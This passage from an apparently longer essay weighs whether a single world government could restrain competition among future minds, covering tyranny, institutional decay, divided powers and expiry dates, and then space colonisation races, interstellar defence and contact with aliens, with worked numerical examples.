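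Putting everyone under one government doesn't by itself increase the average amount of bad government. If ten equal states each have a 10 per cent chance of becoming tyrannies, on average a tenth of the people will live under one, the same as with a single world government that has a 10 per cent chance. But a failure lasts longer when the government has no neighbours. Suppose a good government has a 1 per cent chance of turning bad each year, and a bad one with neighbours has a 4 per cent chance of recovering. In the long run it is bad a fifth of the time (1/(1 + 4)). If a bad government without neighbours has only a 0.1 per cent chance of recovering each year, it is bad 91 per cent of the time. To be bad only a fifth of the time, a singleton would have to be forty times less likely to turn bad each year.

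### Tyranny

In *The totalitarian threat*, Bryan Caplan writes that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and that they needed only a small part of this brutality to stay in power. They used the rest to turn ordinary, fairly selfish people into willing servants of the state. Most people resist being remade, so the rulers had to threaten them and carry out the threats on a huge scale to make them credible. A singleton that wants to control which kinds of mind spread also has plans for what its population should be like. A tax on outsourcing is a very mild way to pursue those plans, but if the tax didn't work, the singleton might try something harsher.

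According to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan stresses foreign armies and succession among the forces that ended past regimes. He argues that successors such as Khrushchev, who followed Stalin, relaxed their regimes partly because they could compare their countries with freer ones.

A totalitarian regime could try to keep its future leaders from learning about the outside world, but then it would fall behind countries with better-informed leaders. Caplan calls this the "totalitarian dilemma" in a post on Econlib (2005). A world government avoids the dilemma because it has no outside world to hide and no rivals to fall behind. It could even stop scientific and economic progress to make itself safer. In a passage that Assadi quotes, Caplan points out that officials can follow the rule "Avoid all change" more easily than a rule to avoid only the changes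 that endanger the regime.

North Korea is an awkward case for this argument. The same family has kept power there through two successions, despite bordering a much richer country for decades. If the example of a better neighbor often fails to bring down a tyranny, then having no neighbors is less of a drawback for a singleton. But the North Korean regime has only preserved itself in a small territory, and some of its people have escaped, which would be impossible under a world tyranny.

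Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand (Econlib (2008)). *Stable totalitarianism*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the chance below 1 per cent for roughly the next century, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. These estimates are closer than they look, because Caplan's 5 per cent, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about half a per cent per century. The organisation's earlier profile called the risk "much lower" than Caplan's figure, arguing that few tyrannies would be truly perpetual, but Caplan's estimate only requires one to last a thousand years.

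Anyone deciding whether to create a singleton needs to know the risk of lasting tyranny if a world government forms, but Caplan's 5 per cent also counts the futures in which none does. If the chance that one forms in the next thousand years is 25 per cent, his estimate implies a 20 per cent risk that it would become a lasting tyranny (5/25). If the chance is 60 per cent, the implied risk is about 8 per cent. These figures include governments that a tyrant creates by conquest, so the risk for one formed by consent could be lower.

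Caplan also worries about the reasons people would give for uniting. Fascists and communists both claimed that the world faced a grave danger that justified great sacrifices. Caplan thinks exaggerated fears of a future catastrophe could lead people to accept a world government that later becomes totalitarian, though he adds that he has never lost a night's sleep over the possibility. The evolutionary argument for a singleton also uses a future catastrophe as a reason to unite. This is a good reason to ask for better evidence than a frightening story, though it doesn't make the argument false.

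### Decay

Robin Hanson worries that a world government might decay even without a tyrant. In *Will World Government Rot?* on Overcoming Bias, he distinguishes complex systems that keep improving, such as biospheres and industries with many competing firms, from those that tend to decay, such as individual organisms, large software systems, legal codes, old firms and empires. He asks which group a world government would belong to.

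Software shows the mechanism best. Programmers add features and patches haphazardly, and once-separate parts come to depend on one another. Suppose a change to one part has a 5 per cent chance of breaking each part that depends on it. With two dependent parts, about 10 per cent of changes break something. With fifty, 92 per cent of changes do (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), so people stop making them. A thorough reorganisation, like the emperor Justinian's of Roman law, can help for a while, but the owners of a large program nearly always throw it away eventually and write a new one. They can do this because they are outside the program, whereas nobody is outside a singleton to replace it. A reorganisation would also need the approval of officials who had grown used to the old arrangement.

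The historical evidence is harder to use. Overcoming Bias' *Civs Rot* picks out periods when a civilisation was impressively rich and unified, then looks at what came before and after. The highest points of any record have lower points on either side, so this method would find a decline even if nothing were rotting. Hanson also cites a 2023 study of premodern states, which he says shows that they decayed with age. That is better evidence because it follows states through their whole lives, but those states had neighbours that could destroy a weak one. A singleton would have no such neighbours, so it might decay just as much without ever falling.

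Hanson leaves the question open, and asks whether keeping a world government simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay. Industries that improve have many firms, and a singleton could contain many firms too. But its top level, which by definition has no competitor, is the part most exposed to decay.

### Values that are already drifting

A singleton might also protect the wrong values very efficiently. Hanson thinks that human culture has been drifting into maladaptation, meaning habits that make a society less able to sustain itself. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, he reasons that selection between cultures, like selection between species, does more to produce useful adaptations than selection within them. Selection between cultures has become much weaker, because there are fewer cultures and because famine and war destroy them less often.

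On Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes how hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures became a few hundred national ones, and then a single culture shared by the world's elites. Activists change this culture quickly, for reasons mostly unrelated to whether the culture will last. The main pressure left is the difference in birth rates between groups, which takes centuries to have much effect. He expects that insular and fertile groups like the Amish may eventually replace the present civilisation.

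Robin Hanson objects to a "good" world government that would protect shared human values from competition, because those values drift and the government would protect the drift too (Overcoming Bias). The worst case in *Beware Competent World Govt* (Overcoming Bias) is a government that is very good at its job and aims to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents. It would stop rivals from arising while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction. If couples averaged 1.5 children, each generation would be three-quarters the size of the last, and 8 billion people would become about 25 million after twenty generations.

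Hanson's remedy is to let capitalism run most of life, for example by allowing investors to pay parents to raise profitable children. Bostrom wanted a singleton to escape that sort of world. Hanson answers, in *Our Big Oops* on Overcoming Bias, that "maladaptive lineages go away", so people who want to achieve anything through their descendants need those descendants to survive.

I think this treats two different requirements as one. A way of life has to grow as fast as its rivals if it has any, but otherwise it only has to sustain itself. The shrinking population isn't even sustaining itself, and a singleton would have to notice and correct that. But it wouldn't have to choose the fastest-growing culture, and its taxes and subsidies would partly determine which cultures could sustain themselves. Digital minds could also make up a shortfall in numbers by copying themselves.

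Hanson is not entirely opposed to strong government. He invented futarchy, a system in which voters choose goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, on Overcoming Bias, he admits that he can't think of a more promising way to fix cultural drift. But futarchy could make matters worse if people gave it a bad goal, and he thinks most societies may use it for other purposes.

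### Honest mistakes

A singleton could have good intentions, stable values and capable officials, and still be wrong about what is worth keeping. Suppose it concludes that only minds organised like human brains are conscious, and taxes all other kinds to make room for them. If the theory is false, the singleton is driving out many conscious beings, and it may never find out, because the minds it has removed can't argue their case. A tax is safer than a ban in this respect, because it leaves some of those minds alive for later generations to study.

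Assadi notes that choosing the future takes coordination and a great deal of knowledge about long-run consequences, and leaves open whether anyone could know enough. Hanson's account of prehistory gives an example of how such a choice might have gone wrong. Forager bands had norms against bragging, threats and secret alliances. Hanson argues that people became cleverer largely by learning to get round those norms while seeming to keep them. If he is right, a Stone Age singleton that enforced the norms perfectly would have suppressed one of the main causes of human intelligence while everyone thought it was doing good.

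*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) explains why cleverer planners wouldn't necessarily avoid this. Much of what people know about their own wants can't be put into words, and they reveal it only when they choose between real options at real prices. On a stronger version of the argument, which goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, some of this information doesn't exist until somebody makes the choice. An AI might be far better than the Soviet planners at combining information, but it would still need a source for it. If a singleton forbids a way of life, it also loses the information that people's choices about it would have provided.

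Goldstein and Salib use Karl Marx as a historical example. He saw real dangers in industrial capitalism, such as falling wages and concentrated wealth, and concluded that only a complete change of system could deal with them. Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democratic governments adjusted in ways nobody could have predicted, and they think that people who worry about the far future underestimate such adjustments. But one failed forecast doesn't show that the next will fail. The adjustments also included the welfare state, so the example supports intervention that a society can revise, and doesn't show that a society should leave competition alone.

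### Keeping different societies inside

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could maintain an "internal ecology" of different societies. People could compare these societies and move between them, and one society could try what another had forbidden. This would help against stagnation and honest mistakes but would do little against tyranny, because a tyrant could abolish the arrangement.

Goldstein and Salib imagine something similar on a much larger scale, with many levels of government spread across space. The widest levels have the weakest rules, little more than peaceful relations require, and some planets mostly govern themselves.

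Whether this brings selection back depends on what the societies can gain from one another. Suppose two regions start with a million digital residents each. The first is pleasant and forbids copying. In the second, each year, copying adds 5 per cent to the population and 2 per cent of residents leave for the first region, where they stop copying. After a century the first region has 13 million residents, or 41 per cent of the total, and the second has 19 million. If resources or votes are allocated by population, the second region gains control even though people are leaving it.

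The singleton could prevent this by fixing each region's share of land, energy and computing power, whatever its population. People could still leave a bad region, but no region would gain by growing. Hanson would probably object that cultures which can't lose anything have no reason to improve. As a compromise, the singleton could let migrants take a share of resources with them but grant no extra resources for copies, so that regions compete to be places where people want to live. This is still selection, though of a kind the singleton has chosen, and regions would soon look for ways to attract or keep residents without treating them well, such as advertising or making it hard to leave.

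### A narrow mandate

The singleton could instead regulate only the most dangerous kinds of competition. A reader of Overcoming Bias proposed a central body that handles planet-wide threats, guarantees human rights and leaves almost everything else to others.

Limiting the number of traits a singleton rules on helps most against honest mistakes. If it judges each trait correctly 90 per cent of the time and rules on twenty traits, it has a 12 per cent chance of making no mistakes (0.9²⁰). If it rules on three, the chance is 73 per cent.

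But selection continues on everything outside the mandate. If the mandate covered only theft and violence, type B would still outgrow type A, whose share would fall from 90 to 18 per cent in a century, as in the earlier example. A would be safe and much richer than before, so the narrow mandate is enough if the aim is only for A to survive, but not if A's way of life should also keep a large part of the universe.

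It may also be hard to keep the mandate narrow. An agency that can enforce three prohibitions on everyone can probably enforce a fourth, and new technology will keep creating reasons to add one. Hanson points out that as outside competition weakens, governments become freer to suppress dissent and entrench themselves. A written limit on the agency will hold only if somebody else has the power to enforce it.

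### Divided powers

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers a future in which the first project to build AGI becomes a world government more or less by default. It tentatively recommends that several democratic governments control the project, because if one became authoritarian the others could oppose it.

Suppose a body has five members and any major action needs four votes. If each member has an independent 10 per cent chance of backing a seizure of power, the chance that at least four do is about 0.05 per cent. The rule also makes the body slower to do its job. If each member has an independent 80 per cent chance of recognising a real danger, the chance that at least four do is only 74 per cent. The members' chances may not be independent, since a war or a panic could push all five in the same direction.

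Forethought describes how selection could return through the voting rules. Once countries can create digital citizens, or raise children in artificial wombs with robot carers, a country could take control just by growing its population. If two countries start with 100 million citizens each and only one doubles its population every year, that country will have 97 per cent of the votes after five years under one person, one vote.

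Forethought proposes fixing each country's voting power in advance. In the example, both countries would keep half the votes, so neither could gain control of the chamber by growing. Forethought concedes that the votes may become very disproportionate to population. After five years, each citizen of the faster-growing country would have one thirty-second of the vote of a citizen of the other. Fixed votes also don't limit power outside the chamber. A country with 32 times the other's population, and perhaps 32 times its wealth, may ignore a vote it has lost. Unless the members also limited growth in military and economic power, the division would last only as long as the strongest member wanted it to.

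### Expiry dates

A singleton's founders could also give it an end date. Forethought wants the first arrangement to be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years, because people will design a better government once they have had more time to think and AI to help them. An end date would also bring back succession, one of the pressures that Caplan says ended past tyrannies.

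The precedent is Intelsat, the international body that ran the first global communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how the United States quickly got interim agreements on favourable terms, including 60.1 per cent of the votes, by promising to negotiate permanent ones later. Important decisions needed more than a simple majority. Negotiations for the permanent agreements began in 1969, and the agreements took effect in 1973.

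The promise held, but Intelsat didn't control anyone's army, and its members could build their own satellites, as several later did. Competition from regional systems and fibre-optic cables helped lead to its privatisation in 2001. A singleton that refused to renegotiate would have no competitors to put pressure on it.

A gap between two arrangements could also undo much of the singleton's work. Suppose type B has 1 per cent of resources when the rules lapse, and the usual growth rates of 10 and 6 per cent apply daily, as they might for software. After 90 days without rules, B has 22 per cent. If B knew the date in advance, it would also have prepared for it. The founders could avoid this by keeping the old rules in force until new ones are ready, but then anyone who liked the old rules could delay the talks forever. A better design might let the ban on dangerous agents continue while the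 officials' other powers expire. Fewer people would then gain from delay, but the ban would be very hard to correct if it turned out to be one of the honest mistakes.

### The singleton one is likely to get

People who argue for a singleton usually have a good one in mind. Carlsmith argues that a competitive world should be compared with the results we can expect from trying to restrain competition, which include stagnation, incompetence and full totalitarianism as well as the singleton its advocates want.

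This can make a large difference. Suppose a competitive world is worth 30, an excellent singleton 100 and a permanent tyranny −100. If a singleton would be either excellent or tyrannical, it is worth creating as long as the chance of tyranny is below 35 per cent. If the realistic alternative to tyranny is a dull and somewhat incompetent singleton worth 40, the chance has to be below about 7 per cent. If a world government has a one-in-four chance of forming, Caplan's estimate implies a figure of 20 per cent, which lies between these limits. Someone who thinks a competitive world would be worth nothing could accept much more risk.

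A state that became a singleton by getting far ahead would start with whatever government it already had. 80,000 Hours reports that about half of all countries are autocracies, according to V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy. A worldwide vote might not be much safer. Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by the armed forces or by one strong leader. The figure was 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the coalition Forethought proposes.

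The essay *Singleton* argues that one world government would also make nuclear war less likely and allow a single strategy against pandemics, but it counts a stable world tyranny as an existential risk. 80,000 Hours thinks some increase in global cooperation is probably worth that risk, but is unsure how to weigh the benefits against it.

Assadi warns that trying to prevent an evolutionary future can raise the risk of global tyranny, and suggests that coordination among several powers may be a more promising goal than a world government. Coordination would probably control selection less completely. But if one of the powers became a tyranny, its people could still compare it with the others, and perhaps leave.

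## Could a singleton hold across space and against outsiders?

A world government could stop being a singleton just because some people left Earth. Suppose it lets a group settle near the Sun and run its own affairs. If the colony captured 1 per cent of the Sun's output, it would have over ten million times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun. The government would still rule everyone on Earth, but it couldn't stop the colony from challenging it or decide which kinds of mind the colonists copied.

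To prevent this, a singleton has to control who leaves. Forethought thinks the singleton could probably stop controlling departures once its own settlers held everything within reach, because anyone who escaped would find nothing unclaimed.

### What the frontier selects for

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models what happens when nobody controls who leaves to colonise space. Small craft called seeds land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and launch more seeds. Colonists who stay longer can launch more seeds, but later. Seeds that are faster, or hardened against dust and cosmic rays, each take more resources, so colonists can launch fewer. Longer flights need fewer stops, but more seeds are lost on the way.

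Let R be a colony's resources at launch, C the resources that each seed uses up, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the flight. The expected number of survivors is then

G = R/(C × A)

At the frontier, where every oasis is still empty, selection pushes G, the number of surviving offspring per colony, down to 1. If each colony had two surviving offspring, some colonists could launch a little earlier, still replace themselves, and pull ahead of the rest. Their descendants would then be the frontier, and this would repeat until nobody could go faster without dying out. A colony might launch a trillion seeds and lose all but one. If the risk per light-year is constant, a million seeds built to face half that risk would do as well as a trillion ordinary ones, so colonists would accept using up to a million times as many resources on each.

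Eudaemonic settlers would fall far behind hasty ones. If two lineages both fly 50 light-years at a time at half the speed of light, each flight takes 100 years. If the eudaemonic lineage spends 150 years at each stop, much of it on things it enjoys, and the hasty one spends 25, their frontiers advance at a fifth and two-fifths of the speed of light, respectively. Even if the eudaemonic lineage leaves Earth 1,000 years earlier, the hasty one overtakes it 400 light-years out. By the time the hasty frontier is 4,000 light-years out, the eudaemonic lineage has at most a thousandth of the settled volume.

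Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. If colonists who fell behind kept their ancestors' preferences, they would hurry to catch up instead of staying to build lasting civilisations.

The model assumes that the first seed to reach an oasis keeps it and that nobody enforces claims to empty ones. It also assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, that technology has stopped improving, and that the expansion has gone on long enough for selection to dominate. A singleton would try to make several of these assumptions false, but enforcing claims at the frontier is hard. In a mailing-list exchange with Wei Dai, Hanson argued that the resources needed to catch colonists who get ahead rise roughly exponentially with their lead, because everyone is already moving at the fastest speed they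 can sustain. Wei Dai replied that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area.

Selection also needs many generations. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, points out that Hanson's colonists settle over short distances, while a civilisation that launches directly at distant galaxies would have few generations. If a hasty type starts as a millionth of the population and gains 1 per cent per generation on the rest, it needs about 1,390 generations to catch up. If each generation travels 50 light-years, that many generations would fit within the width of the Milky Way. After only three generations of long jumps, it would still be about a millionth of the population.

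The race must also end, because the universe is expanding and nobody can ever reach galaxies more than about 16 billion light-years away. Settlers with good values could race until nothing unclaimed was left within reach, then slow down. This is the strategy-stealing assumption applied to space, and it fails if the race uses up most of the resources along the way or changes the settlers' values.

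Slower settlers might also live on what the first wave left behind, though Hanson admits that the model doesn't treat this possibility carefully. Settlers moving at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed would have reached about half its volume at any given time. They might do quite well there, since most starlight and most of the mass of stars could be among the resources that the first wave left because they were slow to use.

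### How far one agency can reach

A singleton that did control its settlers at departure would soon have trouble talking to them. No signal travels faster than light, which allows many generations of software to pass before a distant colony gets an answer:

| Distance | Signal one way | Question and answer | Generations of software copied daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway round the Earth | 0.07 seconds | 0.13 seconds | Less than 1 |
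| Across a structure around the Sun as wide as Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 33 minutes | Less than 1 |
| Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system | 4.4 years | 8.7 years | 3,200 |
| The Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 5 million years | 1.8 billion |

Cheats with a 5 per cent advantage, as in the earlier example, grow from 1 per cent of a population to half in about 95 generations. At Alpha Centauri, they could become a majority about four years before Earth learned they existed. The colony would therefore need its own police, with authority to act without asking Earth first.

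Millidge similarly argues that a single mind would think more slowly the further it spread. A mind the size of the Earth could think at roughly human speed, but one spread around the Sun might have one thought every few minutes. If it included Alpha Centauri, each thought would take years. An AI that wanted to settle other stars would have to create successors that act on their own. How far its realm could spread would depend on how well it aligned them and how quickly they diverged. If it expected them to diverge too much, it would have no reason to send them.

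For example, suppose a loyal colony is worth 1 to the singleton, and a diverged one is worth −3 because it may become a rival. Another colony is then worth founding only if it has at least a 75 per cent chance of being loyal. If each flight of 50 light-years brings a 1 per cent chance of divergence, and diverged colonies never return to the original goals, the singleton should stop after 28 flights, or 1,400 light-years. If the chance of divergence is 0.01 per cent per flight, it can continue for over 140,000 light-years, more than the width of the galaxy.

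Forethought is more optimistic. It thinks that, with enough error correction, expeditions could spread across many galaxies and keep their original values. Colonies that had developed different methods could settle their differences using a procedure they had all brought unchanged from home. A more cautious civilisation could limit itself to a few nearby stars, which messages reach in a few years, and still outlive the Earth.

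Colonies that share a goal but can't consult one another are a borderline case of a singleton. They resemble Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code more than a government. They could still interfere with one another, for example by sending settlers to the same star without knowing of each other's plans. The founders would have to foresee such conflicts, because no court could settle them in time.

### What to settle before departure

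Hanson (2008) argues that the mix of personalities among future colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A singleton would have the most control over that mix before any colonists left.

A temporary ban on leaving would be the simplest policy, and it might sacrifice very little. Sandberg shows that a later, faster ship arrives first if

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

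where L is the distance, v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the earlier and later ships, and d is the delay. For a target a billion light-years away and ships near the speed of light, gaining a millionth of the speed of light makes up for waiting 1,000 years. Even settlers who cared only about speed might therefore accept a long pause if they expected better engines. In Hanson's model, too, frontier colonists facing a constant risk per light-year don't leave until growth at home has begun to slow.

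But a group with fewer resources would lose an open race, so it has a reason to leave early and in secret. Suppose one group turns half its mass into probes and converts the other half perfectly into energy to launch them. By Sandberg's formula, the probes travel at 87 per cent of the speed of light. A group with twice the mass can send equally heavy probes to the same places at 97 per cent. Its probes arrive about 120 years earlier at a star 1,000 light-years away, and about 120,000 years earlier at a galaxy a million light-years away. A singleton that controlled most of the solar system could use this advantage to claim everything before its rivals arrived, although dust may prevent either side from going so fast.

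The singleton could also give every expedition a design that nobody could change later. This would limit divergence but, like daily resets, would keep the settlers from learning.

A more flexible approach would be to send escorts, AI systems loyal to the singleton that would travel with each group of settlers, watch what it built and stop anything dangerous. Jordan Stone, in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), wants a system of this kind to spread with settlers or ahead of them. It would have to know every route to a galaxy-wide catastrophe, watch for all of them and be able to intervene. Stone says these requirements "basically describe God". The escorts would also be successors to the singleton that could diverge from it, and, like watchers at home, they would have to keep up with the agents they watched.

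Stone worries that any one of many independent star systems could start a disaster that spreads to the rest. If 100 million systems each have a one-in-a-billion chance per century of doing so, the chance of at least one such disaster is about 10 per cent in the first century and 63 per cent over ten centuries. These odds are hypothetical, but they show how a very small risk in each system could add up to a large total risk.

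Stone suggests that later missions could catch up with early settlers and invite them to join the common government. A ship travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light would take about 440 years to reach Alpha Centauri. A ship at half the speed of light could leave 400 years later and still arrive almost 30 years before it. This wouldn't work with settlers who had already left at close to the speed of light.

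### Does war between stars favour defenders?

If defenders nearly always win, a restrained society can keep what it has settled even with unrestrained neighbours. Sandberg assumes that claimed resources are safe, because a civilisation that can convert matter into energy can destroy its own resources before an invader takes them. Suppose a star system is worth 100, an invasion uses up 10, and the defenders can destroy 95 before they lose. The invader uses up 10 to gain 5, so it ends up 5 worse off than if it had not invaded.

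The argument doesn't apply to an invader that wants something other than resources, such as the defenders' destruction. It may also apply less well to eudaemonic societies, because a society that prefers surrender to destruction can't easily make the threat credible unless it has handed the decision to a machine.

Distance helps defenders too. A missile fired from Andromeda at 90 per cent of the speed of light would arrive about 280,000 years after the light from its launch. A laser beam would arrive without warning, but whoever fired it would see the target as it was 2.5 million years earlier and would have to predict where it would be 2.5 million years later. The beam could hit a planet on a predictable orbit but would probably miss a habitat that changed course at random. A missile fired at the same speed from a star ten light-years away would give only 13 months' warning, so defence is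 probably harder within a galaxy than between galaxies.

Stone expects attackers to win, but admits this is a minority view. Countries took thousands of years to build, and nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. Stone can't think of any defence against a self-replicating probe that observes its target's defences and redesigns itself to beat them. Nor could anyone defend against vacuum decay, if it is possible, because the destruction would spread at the speed of light. This argument is strong for weapons that destroy everything but weaker for conquest, since an attacker that triggered vacuum decay would gain nothing and die too. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident many people are that defence would win.

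The further behind restraint leaves defenders, the greater the advantage they need. If the eudaemonic lineage with a thousandth of the settled volume devotes 10 per cent of its resources to defence, and the hasty lineage can devote 50 per cent to attack, the attackers have about 5,000 times as much to use. Restraint is then safe only if a successful attack takes more than 5,000 times as many resources as defending against it. Otherwise, a singleton has to stop such rivals from arising anywhere within reach, or give up much of its restraint to keep pace with them.

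Strong defence also has a drawback for a singleton, because the home government might never be able to remove a disloyal colony once it was well established. Weak defence would make the colony easier to remove but also more dangerous while it lasted.

### Meeting other civilisations

No policy on Earth can prevent rivals from evolving elsewhere. A society that has restrained its own competition may one day meet one that hasn't. Civilisations that prefer to stay at home don't travel, so the ones that arrive are more likely than a typical civilisation to have put expansion first.

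Forethought claims that a dominant institution could prevent others from disrupting it. It treats aliens as the main exception, since they might be stronger at first contact. If nobody can threaten occupied territory, each side could keep its own institutions indefinitely, but the outcome is hard to predict if invasion is possible. But Forethought cites models in which humanity's successors probably wouldn't see another civilisation for billions of years, even if aliens are fairly common. About 150 billion years from now, the expansion of space will leave only a few dozen nearby galaxies within reach, so an institution that controlled all of them by then would never face outside interference again.

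A listener raised this problem after Carlsmith's talk on competition. Carlsmith accepted that a restrained civilisation would lose to fully grown power-maximisers, or end up in a wasteful arms race with them. But he thinks the simplest explanation for the lack of any sign of aliens is that life is extremely rare, and he wouldn't be surprised if nobody else were within reach.

Hanson's model slightly weakens that inference, because a region that colonists crossed long ago might also look empty. They would have used the resources that allow fast growth, left the rest, and moved on, perhaps missing a few oases like ours. But the model also predicts a visible wall of activity at some distance, a shortage of fast-growth resources nearby, and perhaps some abandoned equipment. Until someone finds signs of these, Carlsmith's explanation is simpler.

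If aliens exist, a singleton could restrain competition among its own members and still expand quickly. Suppose two civilisations start 2 billion light-years apart and expand towards each other at nearly the speed of light, so that they meet about a billion light-years from each home (ignoring the expansion of the universe). If one waits an extra 1,000 years to choose its goals and design its escorts, the meeting point moves only 500 light-years closer to its home. If it instead always expands at half the speed of light, the meeting point moves about 330 million light-years closer.
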